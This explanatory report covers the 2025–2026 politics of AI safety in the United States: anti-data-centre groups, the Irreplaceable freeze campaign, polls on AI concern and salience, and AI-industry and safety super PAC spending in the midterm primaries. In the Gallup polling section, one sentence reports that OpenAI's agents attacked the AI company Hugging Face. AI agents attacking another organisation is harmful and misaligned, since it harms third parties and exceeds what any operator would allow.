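AI safety groups played little part in the largest popular movement against the AI industry. By spring 2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 states were fighting plans for data centres. They objected to the noise, the loss of land, and the demands on water and electricity. Their petitions and crowded town meetings cost very little and often worked. Local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. These totals count the value of announced plans, some of which would have failed anyway, but the effect is clear in individual cases. In one small Pennsylvania town, residents ended a project with a petition signed by about 1,800 people, six times the attendance at PauseAI's largest march. Elsewhere, the issue went on the ballot.

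Frontier AI needs very large data centres, so people who want to slow it down have an interest in local opposition to building them. But a developer turned away by one county can usually build in another, and residents concerned about their own water supply have no reason to oppose the project there. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI safety, thought the two groups also disagreed on facts, such as those about water use.

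Sanders connected the two causes more successfully. He called for a moratorium on new data centres well before opposition to them became a major issue, and in December 2026 he told the Senate that humanity's survival was at stake. HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*, which relays Axios's reporting, describes this as preparation for the next political fight over AI before the 2028 election.

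### Irreplaceable and the nuclear freeze

Irreplaceable tried to combine all these complaints into one demand. Veterans of the Sunrise Movement and the climate group 350.org launched it on 28 August 2026. It promises its supporters "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". The first two concern who decides how AI is used and who profits from it. The third means preventing AI systems that pose existential risks. Existential risk therefore comes last, after issues closer to most people's lives.

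Its first test was a student walkout on 20 October. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners such as National Nurses United, the Women's March, Public Citizen and Food & Water Watch. Organisers expected participants at more than 50 locations. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reports that dozens took part at one New York campus.

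Students adapted the message to their own concerns. At Florida A&M University they talked about surveillance and automated hiring (WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*). An organiser in Denver wanted a statewide moratorium on data centres, and a student who led a nearby walkout worried about the climate and programmers' jobs (Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*). In Boston the president of the state teachers' union asked for "schools, not screens" (Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House*, 2026). Fox 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* said the students wanted to freeze data centre development, although it also reported the organisers' demand, which was a freeze on AI development itself.

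In the first week of December, Irreplaceable followed the walkout with its seven-figure campaign for a halt to frontier AI. Phil Aroneanu, its executive director, told the Associated Press that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good laws. He expected a sudden collapse of the case for letting AI companies do as they like. The campaign is too new to have had any documented effect.

Irreplaceable took the word "freeze" from the early 1980s movement to stop the nuclear arms race. It tells supporters that experts called that idea naive, that a million people then filled Central Park in June 1982, and that Washington and Moscow "stepped back from the brink". The journalist Garrison Lovely gives a fuller account in The Nation's *Freeze AI!*. In 1980 the defence analyst Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying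 nuclear weapons. Activists put the idea on the ballot in three Massachusetts districts and won 59% of the vote, in places that Reagan carried. Religious groups, especially the Catholic bishops, were among the movement's most important backers. In 1983 the House passed a symbolic freeze resolution by 278 to 149.

The movement never achieved a freeze, but Lovely argues that it pushed Reagan towards arms control and helped make possible the later agreements that shrank both arsenals by more than 80%. Conservatives remember it less favourably, and Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Historians can debate how much credit for the reductions belongs to the marchers rather than to Reagan, Gorbachev and the Soviet Union's troubles.

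Even on Lovely's account, the AI campaign lacks one of the original's main strengths. Forsberg asked both superpowers to stop together, which answered the fear of falling behind. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* aims at federal legislation and does not mention China. Employees of AI companies came closer to Forsberg's idea in July 2026, when they signed a letter asking for international tools to verify a slowdown. Irreplaceable's plan is also slow for people who fear that superintelligence is near. It foresees binding rules by January 2030, and ControlAI thinks superintelligence could arrive before then.

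### Extinction or familiar harms

Advocates disagree about what to tell people first. Sherman worries mainly about extinction but thinks the movement has to "take side roads" through children's safety, jobs and data centres. Alex McCoy, who organised the left for Humans First before the group turned conservative, told Transformer that talk of extinction would never bring hundreds of people to a protest. He thinks the familiar harms arise because a few investors and executives are gathering enormous power and nobody can hold them to account.

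The best evidence on this question supports them. In a randomised trial in March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental damage scored 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores are relative, not percentages of people willing to act. The participants were British, and signing a petition is easier than changing a vote. But the gap is very large, and it fits the difference in turnout between PauseAI's marches and meetings about data centres.

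Some people prefer to be blunt about the danger anyway. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs a research group, found that strangers in bars and taxis lost interest when he used technical terms but wanted to hear more when he said, "I think we might all die." Katja Grace had similar conversations with drivers in 2022, but both accounts are weak evidence. A stronger argument for bluntness is that people who join a campaign over electricity bills can leave once the bills come down.

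In 2023, critics of the pause letter feared that talk of extinction would distract the public from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms. This suggests that leading with extinction does not distract people from other problems, though it may still fail to persuade them.

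### Broad alliances and party politics

Leicht objects to detours into other causes because the movement may never return to its own. Early in 2025 he warned AI safety groups against seeking quick wins with environmentalists who oppose data centres or with industries that fear for jobs. He said opponents would blame the groups for every bad law their partners passed, and the groups would find it harder to change course later. That September he argued that a popular movement would adopt misguided proposals and tie serious organisations to people who looked like cranks. Nguyen expected that passionate newcomers with a poor understanding of AI would outnumber the people who knew the subject.

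McCoy answered that Congress will legislate on AI whether or not the AI safety community takes part, and that organised groups will decide what the laws contain. If the community avoids politics, he argued, the laws won't address its concerns. The moratorium vote is the best example supporting his argument, although the partners in that fight only had to agree on what to block.

With the October walkout, Irreplaceable got nurses, teachers and students to support a freeze on AI, which PauseAI had not managed in three years. In several cities, however, the demand that reached local viewers was about surveillance or data centres. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that climate groups can disagree about almost everything because they share one goal, slowing and reversing global warming. She was not sure people worried about AI could ever agree on a single goal. "Freeze AI" is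 an attempt at one, but freezing new data centres and freezing the training of larger models are different policies, and a legislator could vote for the first and feel she had done enough.

A mass movement might also turn AI into a partisan issue. De Simone wanted to avoid "at all costs" what had happened to climate change in the United States. The nuclear freeze shows the same risk. It began with support in districts that Reagan won, but by 1984 every major Democratic candidate for president had endorsed it, and Reagan's victory in 49 states looked like a rejection of the idea. Randy Kehler, who had first put the freeze on the ballot, regretted working with politicians who supported it only to express their dislike of Reagan.

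Irreplaceable could easily repeat this, because most of its partners are on the left and it collects donations through ActBlue, which Democratic candidates use. The conservative campaign partly protects against a partisan split, since Republicans who hear the case from Kremer and Bannon have less reason to see it as a Democratic cause. Separate campaigns may work better than mixed ones, as Kremer found, but their demands can also diverge. A Republican who wants Trump to approve new models and a nurse who wants to freeze them might not support the same bill.

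Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, thought money had already divided the field. In her view, policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or resist, and civil rights get too little attention either way.

### The astroturfing charge

Some of Trump's allies accused Humans First of astroturfing, which means presenting a campaign run by donors or professionals as a spontaneous movement of citizens. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes the newsletter The Dossier, argued that effective altruists had repackaged a programme of regulation to sell it to conservatives. The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, counted $5.9 billion in spending by the effective altruism movement over six years and said the movement hired Republican lobbyists as "cover". That total covers grants and political causes of many kinds, so it is weak evidence of how much went into AI campaigns,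 and weaker still of how much, if any, went to Humans First.

Humans First did come out of the Center for AI Safety, as its critics say, and Open Philanthropy had funded the centre with Dustin Moskovitz's money. Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given to the centre for several years, that Humans First was already independent when she joined, and that it had taken nothing from him. "I don't know who he is," she said. She also accused her critics of taking money from AI companies.

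Her answer deals with Moskovitz but does not say who did pay. The charge of a false front is weaker against the people involved. Bannon had given Hawley a platform against the moratorium a year earlier, and conservatives had distrusted the technology companies long before they received any money for it. A group started with outside help can still speak for people who hold its views. The name "grassroots" is harder to defend, because the organisation changed its politics within a month of its first public meeting, and members rarely make such a change on their own.

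Irreplaceable faces a similar complaint. It offered organisers $2,000 a week and has not named its donors, according to *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*, a report on the cryptocurrency news site Protos. Publishing the donors' names would settle much of the argument. Paying organisers is normal in unions and political campaigns, and a student who walks out of class is not doing it for the money. More awkwardly, Irreplaceable also came out of the Center for AI Safety, at least according to the founder of an AI safety fellowship. Ornstein, who had helped to organise Humans First's meeting in March, was working for both Irreplaceable and the centre by August. One nonprofit thus helped start both a conservative and a progressive campaign on AI. Supporters of either might want to know that, just as officials in 2022 might have wanted to know that CSET and the Horizon fellows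 had the same funder.

### Too few groups with one strategy

By mid-2026 Leicht had a different complaint, arguing in *The Flood* that a handful of organisations dominate AI safety politics in Washington and have all made the same bet. His main example is the bill that Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted. It would have turned the strongest state laws on frontier AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and given more money to the federal centre that tests models. In return, states would have lost much of their power to regulate AI development. He thought the gains for safety were real and the concession open to debate.

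The leading groups rejected it outright. ARI ran advertisements against Trahan that left out the bill's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. One ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht saw two reasons for the rejection. The groups believed that public concern would keep growing and that they could get a better deal later. They had also committed themselves to the alliance that beat the moratorium, and its child-safety groups and unions would never give up state laws in exchange for rules on frontier models.

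Leicht called both decisions reasonable, admitted that he had liked the draft, and doubted that it would have passed anyway. He was more worried about the next legislator who cares about AI safety but disagrees with the alliance on copyright or privacy, and who has now seen what happens to people who propose a compromise. The problem also reinforces itself, because donors give to groups with a record, and only a few have one. Leicht expected employees of AI companies to become very rich when those companies went public. He warned that giving all their money to the same few groups would provoke a backlash, and that opponents could undo much of its effect while spending far less. He wanted many organisations with different politics, each able to speak to a different part of Washington.

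Leicht also set out the case against his own view. On that argument, Democrats are likely to lead on technology regulation, and none of them can build a majority against unions, child-safety groups, industry and public opinion at once, so a movement with limited money may do best to put everything into one strategy. He replied that money brings diminishing returns. Once a group has found a message that works and a few politicians to promote it, spending millions more mostly makes elections more expensive.

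Leicht's complaint fits the lobbying groups better than the public campaigns, which already ask for different things. PauseAI wants a global halt, Humans First wants Trump to approve new models, and Irreplaceable wants a freeze and a share of the profits. But his remedy is open to the astroturfing charge. If a few donors pay for a conservative group, a progressive group and a technocratic group, each with its own language, critics will say that the three are a single campaign. The new organisations would need donors who disagree with each other. Leicht thinks the AI companies' employees would be such donors, since they belong to both parties and some want to keep the best models inside the laboratories while others want to release them step by step.

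## What polls show about support, salience and party

The groups that rejected Trahan and Obernolte's draft bill believed that public concern about AI would keep growing and get them a better deal later. Polls since 2023 have found a lot of concern in both parties, but it is less clear that concern was still growing in 2026. When Gallup asked Americans that year to name the country's most important problem, hardly anyone mentioned technology.

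### Concern about AI and support for rules

Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% in August 2023 and 50% in June 2025. ChatGPT's first success, the pause letter and Altman's testimony all came during the increase between late 2022 and August 2023, and the surveys cannot separate their effects.

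In July 2023 YouGov polled 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a new think tank that favours caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% preferred to slow AI development down and 8% to speed it up. Respondents supported a federal agency to regulate AI by 56% to 14%. Republican voters favoured the agency by two to one, according to Portfolio's *Kiderült, mennyire rettegnek az emberek a mesterséges intelligenciától* (2023). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the results showed that elite and popular opinion diverged. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* expressed hope that they would embolden policymakers.

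Pollsters that do not campaign on AI have also found majorities for caution. In a 2024 Pew survey cited in RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, 58% were bothered by too little federal regulation of AI and 21% by too much. In a March 2026 NBC News survey reported in Smith's *Poll* (2026), 57% of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. Of the subjects NBC asked about, only the Democratic Party and Iran were less popular than AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a September 2026 survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with a research organisation, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing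 too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

These figures do not form a single trend because each pollster asked a different question. When pollsters have repeated a question, the answers have mostly changed little since 2023. The share of voters who trust the federal government to regulate AI properly fell from 39% in 2023 to 36% in January 2026, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a Gallup (2026) survey, 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier but still slightly above 2023 and 2024. The clearest rise is in workers' fears for their own jobs. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of workers worried about technology making their job obsolete, up seven points in a year.

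In early 2026, 34% of heavy AI users expected AI to harm the country over the next decade, compared with 46% of people who did not use it (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). Using AI may ease people's concerns, but people who like AI are also more likely to use it. Over the same period, Americans as a whole used AI more and liked it less, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

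### How AI compares with other issues

To measure salience, Gallup asks people to name the most important problem facing the country, without suggesting any answers. People can name more than one. The July 2026 poll surveyed a random sample of 1,200 adults by telephone (Gallup 2026). AI has no category of its own, and the closest is "Advancement of computers/technology". The table combines figures from Gallup (2026) with those for later months from Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

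| Share naming each problem, 2026 | January | February | April | July | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of living, inflation | 11% | 8% | 11% | 11% | 13% |
| Immigration | 10% | 20% | 11% | 12% | 10% |
| Healthcare | 5% | 4% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| War in the Middle East | 1% | under 0.5% | 8% | 3% | 7% |
| Computers and technology | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | 1% | under 0.5% | 1% |

The row on the Middle East shows a real rise in salience, from almost nobody naming a war there in February to 8% two months later. Technology rose from under 0.5% in July to 1% in August and September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. This could be the start of a trend, but Gallup had already recorded 1% in April, and in a sample of this size the difference may be only half a dozen people.

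The category probably misses some concern about AI. A truck driver who expects software to take his work may answer "jobs", and someone angry about a data centre may name the cost of living. But unemployment also drew only 1% of answers in September, so it can't include many people worried about AI.

Voters rate AI as a much higher priority when a pollster includes it in a list. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* describes an AP-NORC survey published shortly before the November midterms. About four in ten registered voters said new laws on AI should be a high priority for the next Congress. About eight in ten said the same of lowering living costs, and seven in ten of ending the war with Iran. AI laws ranked about the same as investigating the Trump administration and higher than ending military aid to Israel.

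Four in ten and 1% can both be accurate, and polls on established issues show the same pattern. In September, 3% of adults named healthcare in answer to Gallup's open question. In October, Gallup gave registered voters a list of 11 issues, and half of them called healthcare extremely important to their vote, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. Climate change came last on that list, but 29% called it extremely important, compared with the 1% who had named the environment in September. People answer an open question with whatever is uppermost in their minds, but when given a list they can choose every issue they would be sorry to see neglected. No politician would conclude from healthcare's 3% that voters don't care about it, so AI's 1% is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks.

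On the open-ended question, the gap between support and salience had hardly begun to close by September 2026. Voters in a Fox News poll had seemed to consider AI pressing in May, when 40% said it was extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation and 37% said very urgent, as Balara (2026) reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*. But that question was only about AI, so respondents didn't have to rank it against prices. The October result is better evidence that AI had become an ordinary national issue, though without an earlier reading of the same question, we can't tell from it when that happened. AI also faced growing competition for voters' attention. In November, about 20% of adults named living costs or inflation as the top problem and 16% named the economy, according to UA.News' *Задоволеність ситуацією у США впала до 18%*.

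Congressional staff did not expect AI to matter much in the midterms. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior aides which three issues would matter most to voters. Of those aides, 93% picked inflation, 37% healthcare, 18% immigration and 6% AI or data centres, with almost no difference between the parties. The aides were guessing, and they answered before that summer's incidents, but their guesses affect which bills they spend time on.

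### Which harms worry people

Most people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Seven in ten said so in a Quinnipiac poll, and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of more than 4,400 adults in August 2025, described in Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*, 71% worried that AI would put many people out of work permanently. Far fewer workers, 27% in Gallup's survey, fear for their own job, which suggests that many people still expect job losses to fall on others.

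The same Reuters/Ipsos respondents could express several worries at once, and 77% were concerned about political chaos caused by foreign rivals using AI, while 61% were concerned about AI's demand for electricity. The order was different in a poll that RealClearPolling described in February 2026, where people had to choose their biggest concern. Higher electricity costs came first with 29%, followed by blackouts with 24% and job loss with 21%. The two answers about electricity total 53%, and a list with two kinds of job loss and one answer about electricity might have put a different concern first. Opposition to data centres is strong in any case. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a poll in which 72% opposed having one in their community.

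In a five-country survey, 69% of parents were concerned that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. This figure isn't comparable with the others, because parents asked about their own child naturally express more worry than the general public does when asked about society.

About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC in September 2026 that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, roughly as many as wanted it to protect workers. That answer could reflect fear of extinction by a rogue superintelligence, but it could also reflect concern about who decides a loan application. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans or parole.

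Transformer reported that in a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll, existential risk ranked last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. In AIPI's 2023 poll, however, three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. These results are compatible because people can think AI might eventually end humanity and still worry more about their electricity bills. They also fit the British trial in which extinction moved people to act less than any other harm.

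### How wording changes the answer

AIPI also found that 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This is nearly the same sentence that Hinton, Bengio and the company heads had signed two months earlier. It is easy to agree with, because it compares AI with dangers people already take seriously and respondents don't have to give up any other priority.

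Survey researchers have long known that some people tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, so one survey can produce very different headlines. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% agreed that the use of AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. The two figures add up to 121%, so at least 21% agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but an advocate could publish the first result and a company the second. Only 39.7% agreed that AI would let humans control nature in ways they shouldn't, so most respondents did not simply agree with every statement.

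Questions that offer two opposing choices avoid this problem, but the options can be lopsided. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful development to manage the risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). A month later, Fox asked whether AI use was moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace, and 59% said too quickly. So around a fifth of voters seem to favour care without thinking the present pace is too fast. The options in the 2025 Axios Harris poll were even more lopsided, because choosing speed meant accepting errors. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reported that 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred speed despite errors.

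The choice of question can even produce opposite majorities. Take the matter of which party voters trust on AI:

- In April 2026, Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters which party would handle AI better. The result was Democrats 51%, Republicans 46%.
- In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked adults which party they agreed with on AI policy and counted those who agreed with neither. That group was 51%.

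In Fox's poll, 97% of respondents picked a party, and a majority picked the Democrats. In Pew's, at most 49% can have picked a party, so a majority preferred neither. If opinion was the same in both months, about 48 of Fox's 97 points came from people who would have declined to choose if the pollster had made that easy. Some of the difference may be real, because the populations and dates differ and agreeing with a party is not quite the same as thinking it more competent. But AP-NORC and NBC also found little confidence in either party, and Fox treated its five-point difference as a tie. Pew's question is the better guide to how voters feel, though Fox's may be closer to the choice they face on a ballot.

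Polls that advocates or companies pay for need extra care, though they aren't necessarily wrong. YouGov carried out AIPI's surveys, and the 72% who wanted to slow AI down in 2023 is not far above the 64% whom AP-NORC found in 2026. Sponsors have the most influence over which questions are asked and which results are published. In another AIPI poll, of 1,118 people in September 2023, 63% wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that the survey worded the argument that America should have it before China in five ways, and a majority rejected each one. Testing several wordings is good practice, and industry groups could do the same with the patchwork argument. The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, just before its statement on superintelligence. Bryson Gillette's report on the survey, *Opinions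 on Advanced AI Development* (2025), covers risks and their probability before people's overall position. If the interviews followed the same order, people had been thinking about danger before they gave their overall view.

How pollsters find respondents also matters. Gallup dials random telephone numbers, so it can calculate a margin of error. The Rutgers survey did not draw a random sample of the public, so it is more reliable for large differences than for small ones. In California Insider's *Survey Reveals Growing Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, 88% agreed that AI was advancing faster than our ability to control it, but this does not measure public opinion because the respondents were the outlet's own readers.

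Rankings can also mislead because they include only the items respondents were asked about. Chapman University surveys Americans' fears every year. In 2026 the fear that AI would harm politics ranked third, at 51.9%, and the fear that it would harm the economy ranked seventh, at 49.7%, according to the Bengali-language magazine Kishor Alo (2026). Both questions were new that year, so their place in the top ten does not show that the fears were new.

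### Whether the parties have moved apart

From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to tell Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025 this difference had disappeared, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), which reprints Pew's findings. In 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans in each of the polls below.

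| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | AI will affect the country negatively | 45% | 38% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |

The order has changed, but the size of the gap is uncertain. YouGov (2026) found a difference of five points in the spring, and AP-NORC found one of about 25 points in September. The two pollsters used different samples, so the increase may reflect their methods more than a change among voters. A second AP-NORC survey with the same question would be needed to find out.

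The change probably has a lot to do with who is president. Trump opposes slowing AI down, and 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI in September, so a Democrat who answers "too fast" may partly be judging him. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reported that Democrats had also become more likely than Republicans to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found that most Democrats and independents were doubtful on a similar question, while Republicans were divided. Americans tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it. If that explains the shift, the gap could shrink or reverse under another president.

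Voters in the two parties are closer on what the government should do. Most Democrats and most Republicans told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control and protecting workers were important, and majorities of both told Annenberg that the government had regulated AI too little. But Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats on the environment. A safety bill that opponents could portray as helping China, or that also limited data centres for environmental reasons, might lose Republican voters who would accept the safety rules alone.

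Age may come to matter as much as party, although the polls conflict on which age group is more worried. In January 2026 Fox News found people over 65 more likely than those under 30 to say AI was moving too quickly, but in September AP-NORC found more concern among the young. Annenberg similarly found that 53% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm the country, compared with 32% of those 65 and over. Gallup found that young adults' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in one year.

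### What polls cannot show about votes

None of these surveys measures how many votes AI would change. A person who calls AI laws a high priority may not vote, may live in a district that one party always wins, or may already support the candidate who agrees with her. She may also not know the candidates' positions on AI. Even if she does, she may see no difference between them, which is quite likely given Pew's finding that half the country agrees with neither party on AI.

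Pollsters could better measure how much AI affects votes by showing people pairs of imaginary candidates who differ on AI and also on taxes or abortion, and seeing how often the candidates' positions on AI change people's choices. But the survey itself would draw people's attention to AI, which somebody has to pay to do in a real campaign. Exit polls, which question people who have just voted, avoid some of these problems.

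Much of the argument in Washington nevertheless relies on support figures. In December 2026 the Associated Press presented AP-NORC's 64% figure as part of the outside pressure on Congress. In the same article Nat Purser, whose institute wants audits for all frontier developers, said she was more hopeful about federal rules than a year earlier, partly because the public had become more engaged. She may well be right, but a majority saying that AI is moving too fast doesn't show that the public is engaged.

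## AI money and AI voters in the 2026 elections

The AI industry began preparing for the 2026 elections more than a year ahead, when nobody knew how many votes AI might change. It could copy the recent success of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who had been a senator for 18 years. Brown lost, and many people credit Fairshake with helping to elect the most pro-crypto Congress ever, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

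Fairshake raised a very large sum and used it to punish a few opponents and support friendly candidates in both parties. Sherrod Brown might have lost even without Fairshake's spending against him, since Trump carried Ohio by 11 points in 2024, but few senators would want to risk becoming a target too.

The method suited cryptocurrency better than AI. Weigel (2025) pointed out in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency, while public anger about AI was growing faster than many in both parties had expected. The AI industry also faced rich opponents, some of whom worked in AI.

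### Two networks and their donors

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants a single, light set of national AI rules in place of state laws. It consists of a main super PAC, two affiliates that advertise for candidates (Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans), and a nonprofit called Build American AI, which can run advertisements about issues without naming its donors. Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant, runs the network with Josh Vlasto, a former aide to Chuck Schumer. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* reported that Vlasto was also a spokesman for Fairshake. Vlasto's hiring annoyed the White House. A person familiar with Trump's thinking told NBC News that it was "a slap in the face" from an industry the president had helped so much.

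The network announced much larger sums than it can be shown to have received. In late 2025 Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* credited it with $50 million from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and $50 million from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The network later said it had raised $125 million in the second half of that year. But its main committee reported only $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), a newsletter summary of other outlets' reporting. Andreessen and Horowitz had given $12.5 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna $25 million together, half of what each pair had reportedly promised. The $125 million covers the whole network, including the nonprofit, and may include promises, so outsiders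 cannot check it.

After many OpenAI employees objected, Brockman backed out of giving a further $25 million he had promised. In October 2026 Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said through a spokesman that he would not give again.

Brad Carson, a co-founder of the lobbying group ARI, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, started the rival network in late 2025. It backs candidates who want stricter oversight of AI. Its central organisation is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), and the network also has super PACs for each party. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), Public First Action had raised $80 million before the election, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also funded the network. Transformer reported that, contrary to general belief,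 the company's donations could not be used to influence elections. Even so, a gift that pays for a group's other work frees more of its other donors' money for campaigning.

Meta had its own super PAC, partly to oppose state AI regulation (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Guardrails Alliance formed in June 2026 to counter the industry's spending.

### The first primaries

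Both networks concentrated on primaries. In a district that one party always wins, the primary decides who goes to Congress, and few people vote in it. Advertising can also help a little-known candidate more in a crowded primary than in a general election, where most voters choose their usual party.

In Texas, Leading the Future spent $1.4 million on four Republicans in the March primaries, and all four won or reached a runoff. It also helped Laurie Buckhout win a crowded Republican primary in North Carolina, and spent more than $1 million on Melissa Bean, a Democrat who won in Illinois. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reported that the super PAC then pledged $1.5 million for three Republicans in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. Trump had already endorsed two of them.

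Public First also spent more than $1.6 million in North Carolina to help Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, defeat a progressive challenger. It is hard to say how much she needed the help, because accounts of her win differ. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes it as narrow, while Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, wrote that she "sailed" to victory. The two networks seldom backed opposing candidates, so both could report successes that month.

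### Why the advertisements left out AI

Most of the advertisements did not mention AI. Leading the Future's first advertisement for Chris Gober, one of the Texas Republicans it backed, called him a "Trump conservative" and said he had defended the president against the radical left. Its closest reference to AI was a promise of American technology investment to defeat China.

AI was a poor issue for winning votes in these races. Voters gave it little weight, and most people wanted more regulation, the opposite of what Leading the Future's donors wanted. Republican primary voters cared much more about loyalty to Trump. A super PAC can campaign on whatever message works, because it doesn't need voters to agree with it about AI. It needs the winner to remember its help and other politicians to notice. But a candidate who wins with advertisements about other issues has no mandate from voters on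 AI and no obligation to the donors beyond gratitude.

The early attacks on Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, were an exception. His opponents said his approach to AI would "crush innovation" and put "dysfunctional bureaucrats" in charge, and claimed that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried were backing him. Popular Information found the funding claim inaccurate, since Bores had only received donations from people associated with effective altruism, a movement Bankman-Fried used to fund. Other advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that many Democrats dislike for its work on immigration enforcement. Joe Lonsdale, a supporter of Leading the Future, co-founded Palantir.

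### New York's 12th district

Bores was running in a safely Democratic district in Manhattan to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring after more than 30 years in Congress. No candidate for Congress had made AI safety so central to a well-funded campaign. Bores proposed mandatory reporting and independent safety tests for frontier models, and contingency plans that might include a way to shut AI down in a catastrophe. In April he added a tax on AI to compensate people who lost work to it.

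Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025 and spent more than $8 million against him. He was the only candidate it had opposed by the time of the June primary. Super PACs that favoured AI safety answered with more than $19 million in support:

- Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network, spent more than $13 million.
- You Can Push Back, which the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen funded, spent $3.3 million.
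- DREAM NYC, whose backers included AI workers and people linked to effective altruism, spent $2.5 million.

Employees of AI companies also gave more than $450,000 directly to Bores's campaign. He lost to Micah Lasher, 39% to 35%, with most of the votes counted.

Leading the Future's spending is a weak explanation for this result, because groups supporting Bores spent more than twice as much. Lasher was Nadler's protégé, had the endorsements of Nadler and Governor Hochul, and received at least $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores.

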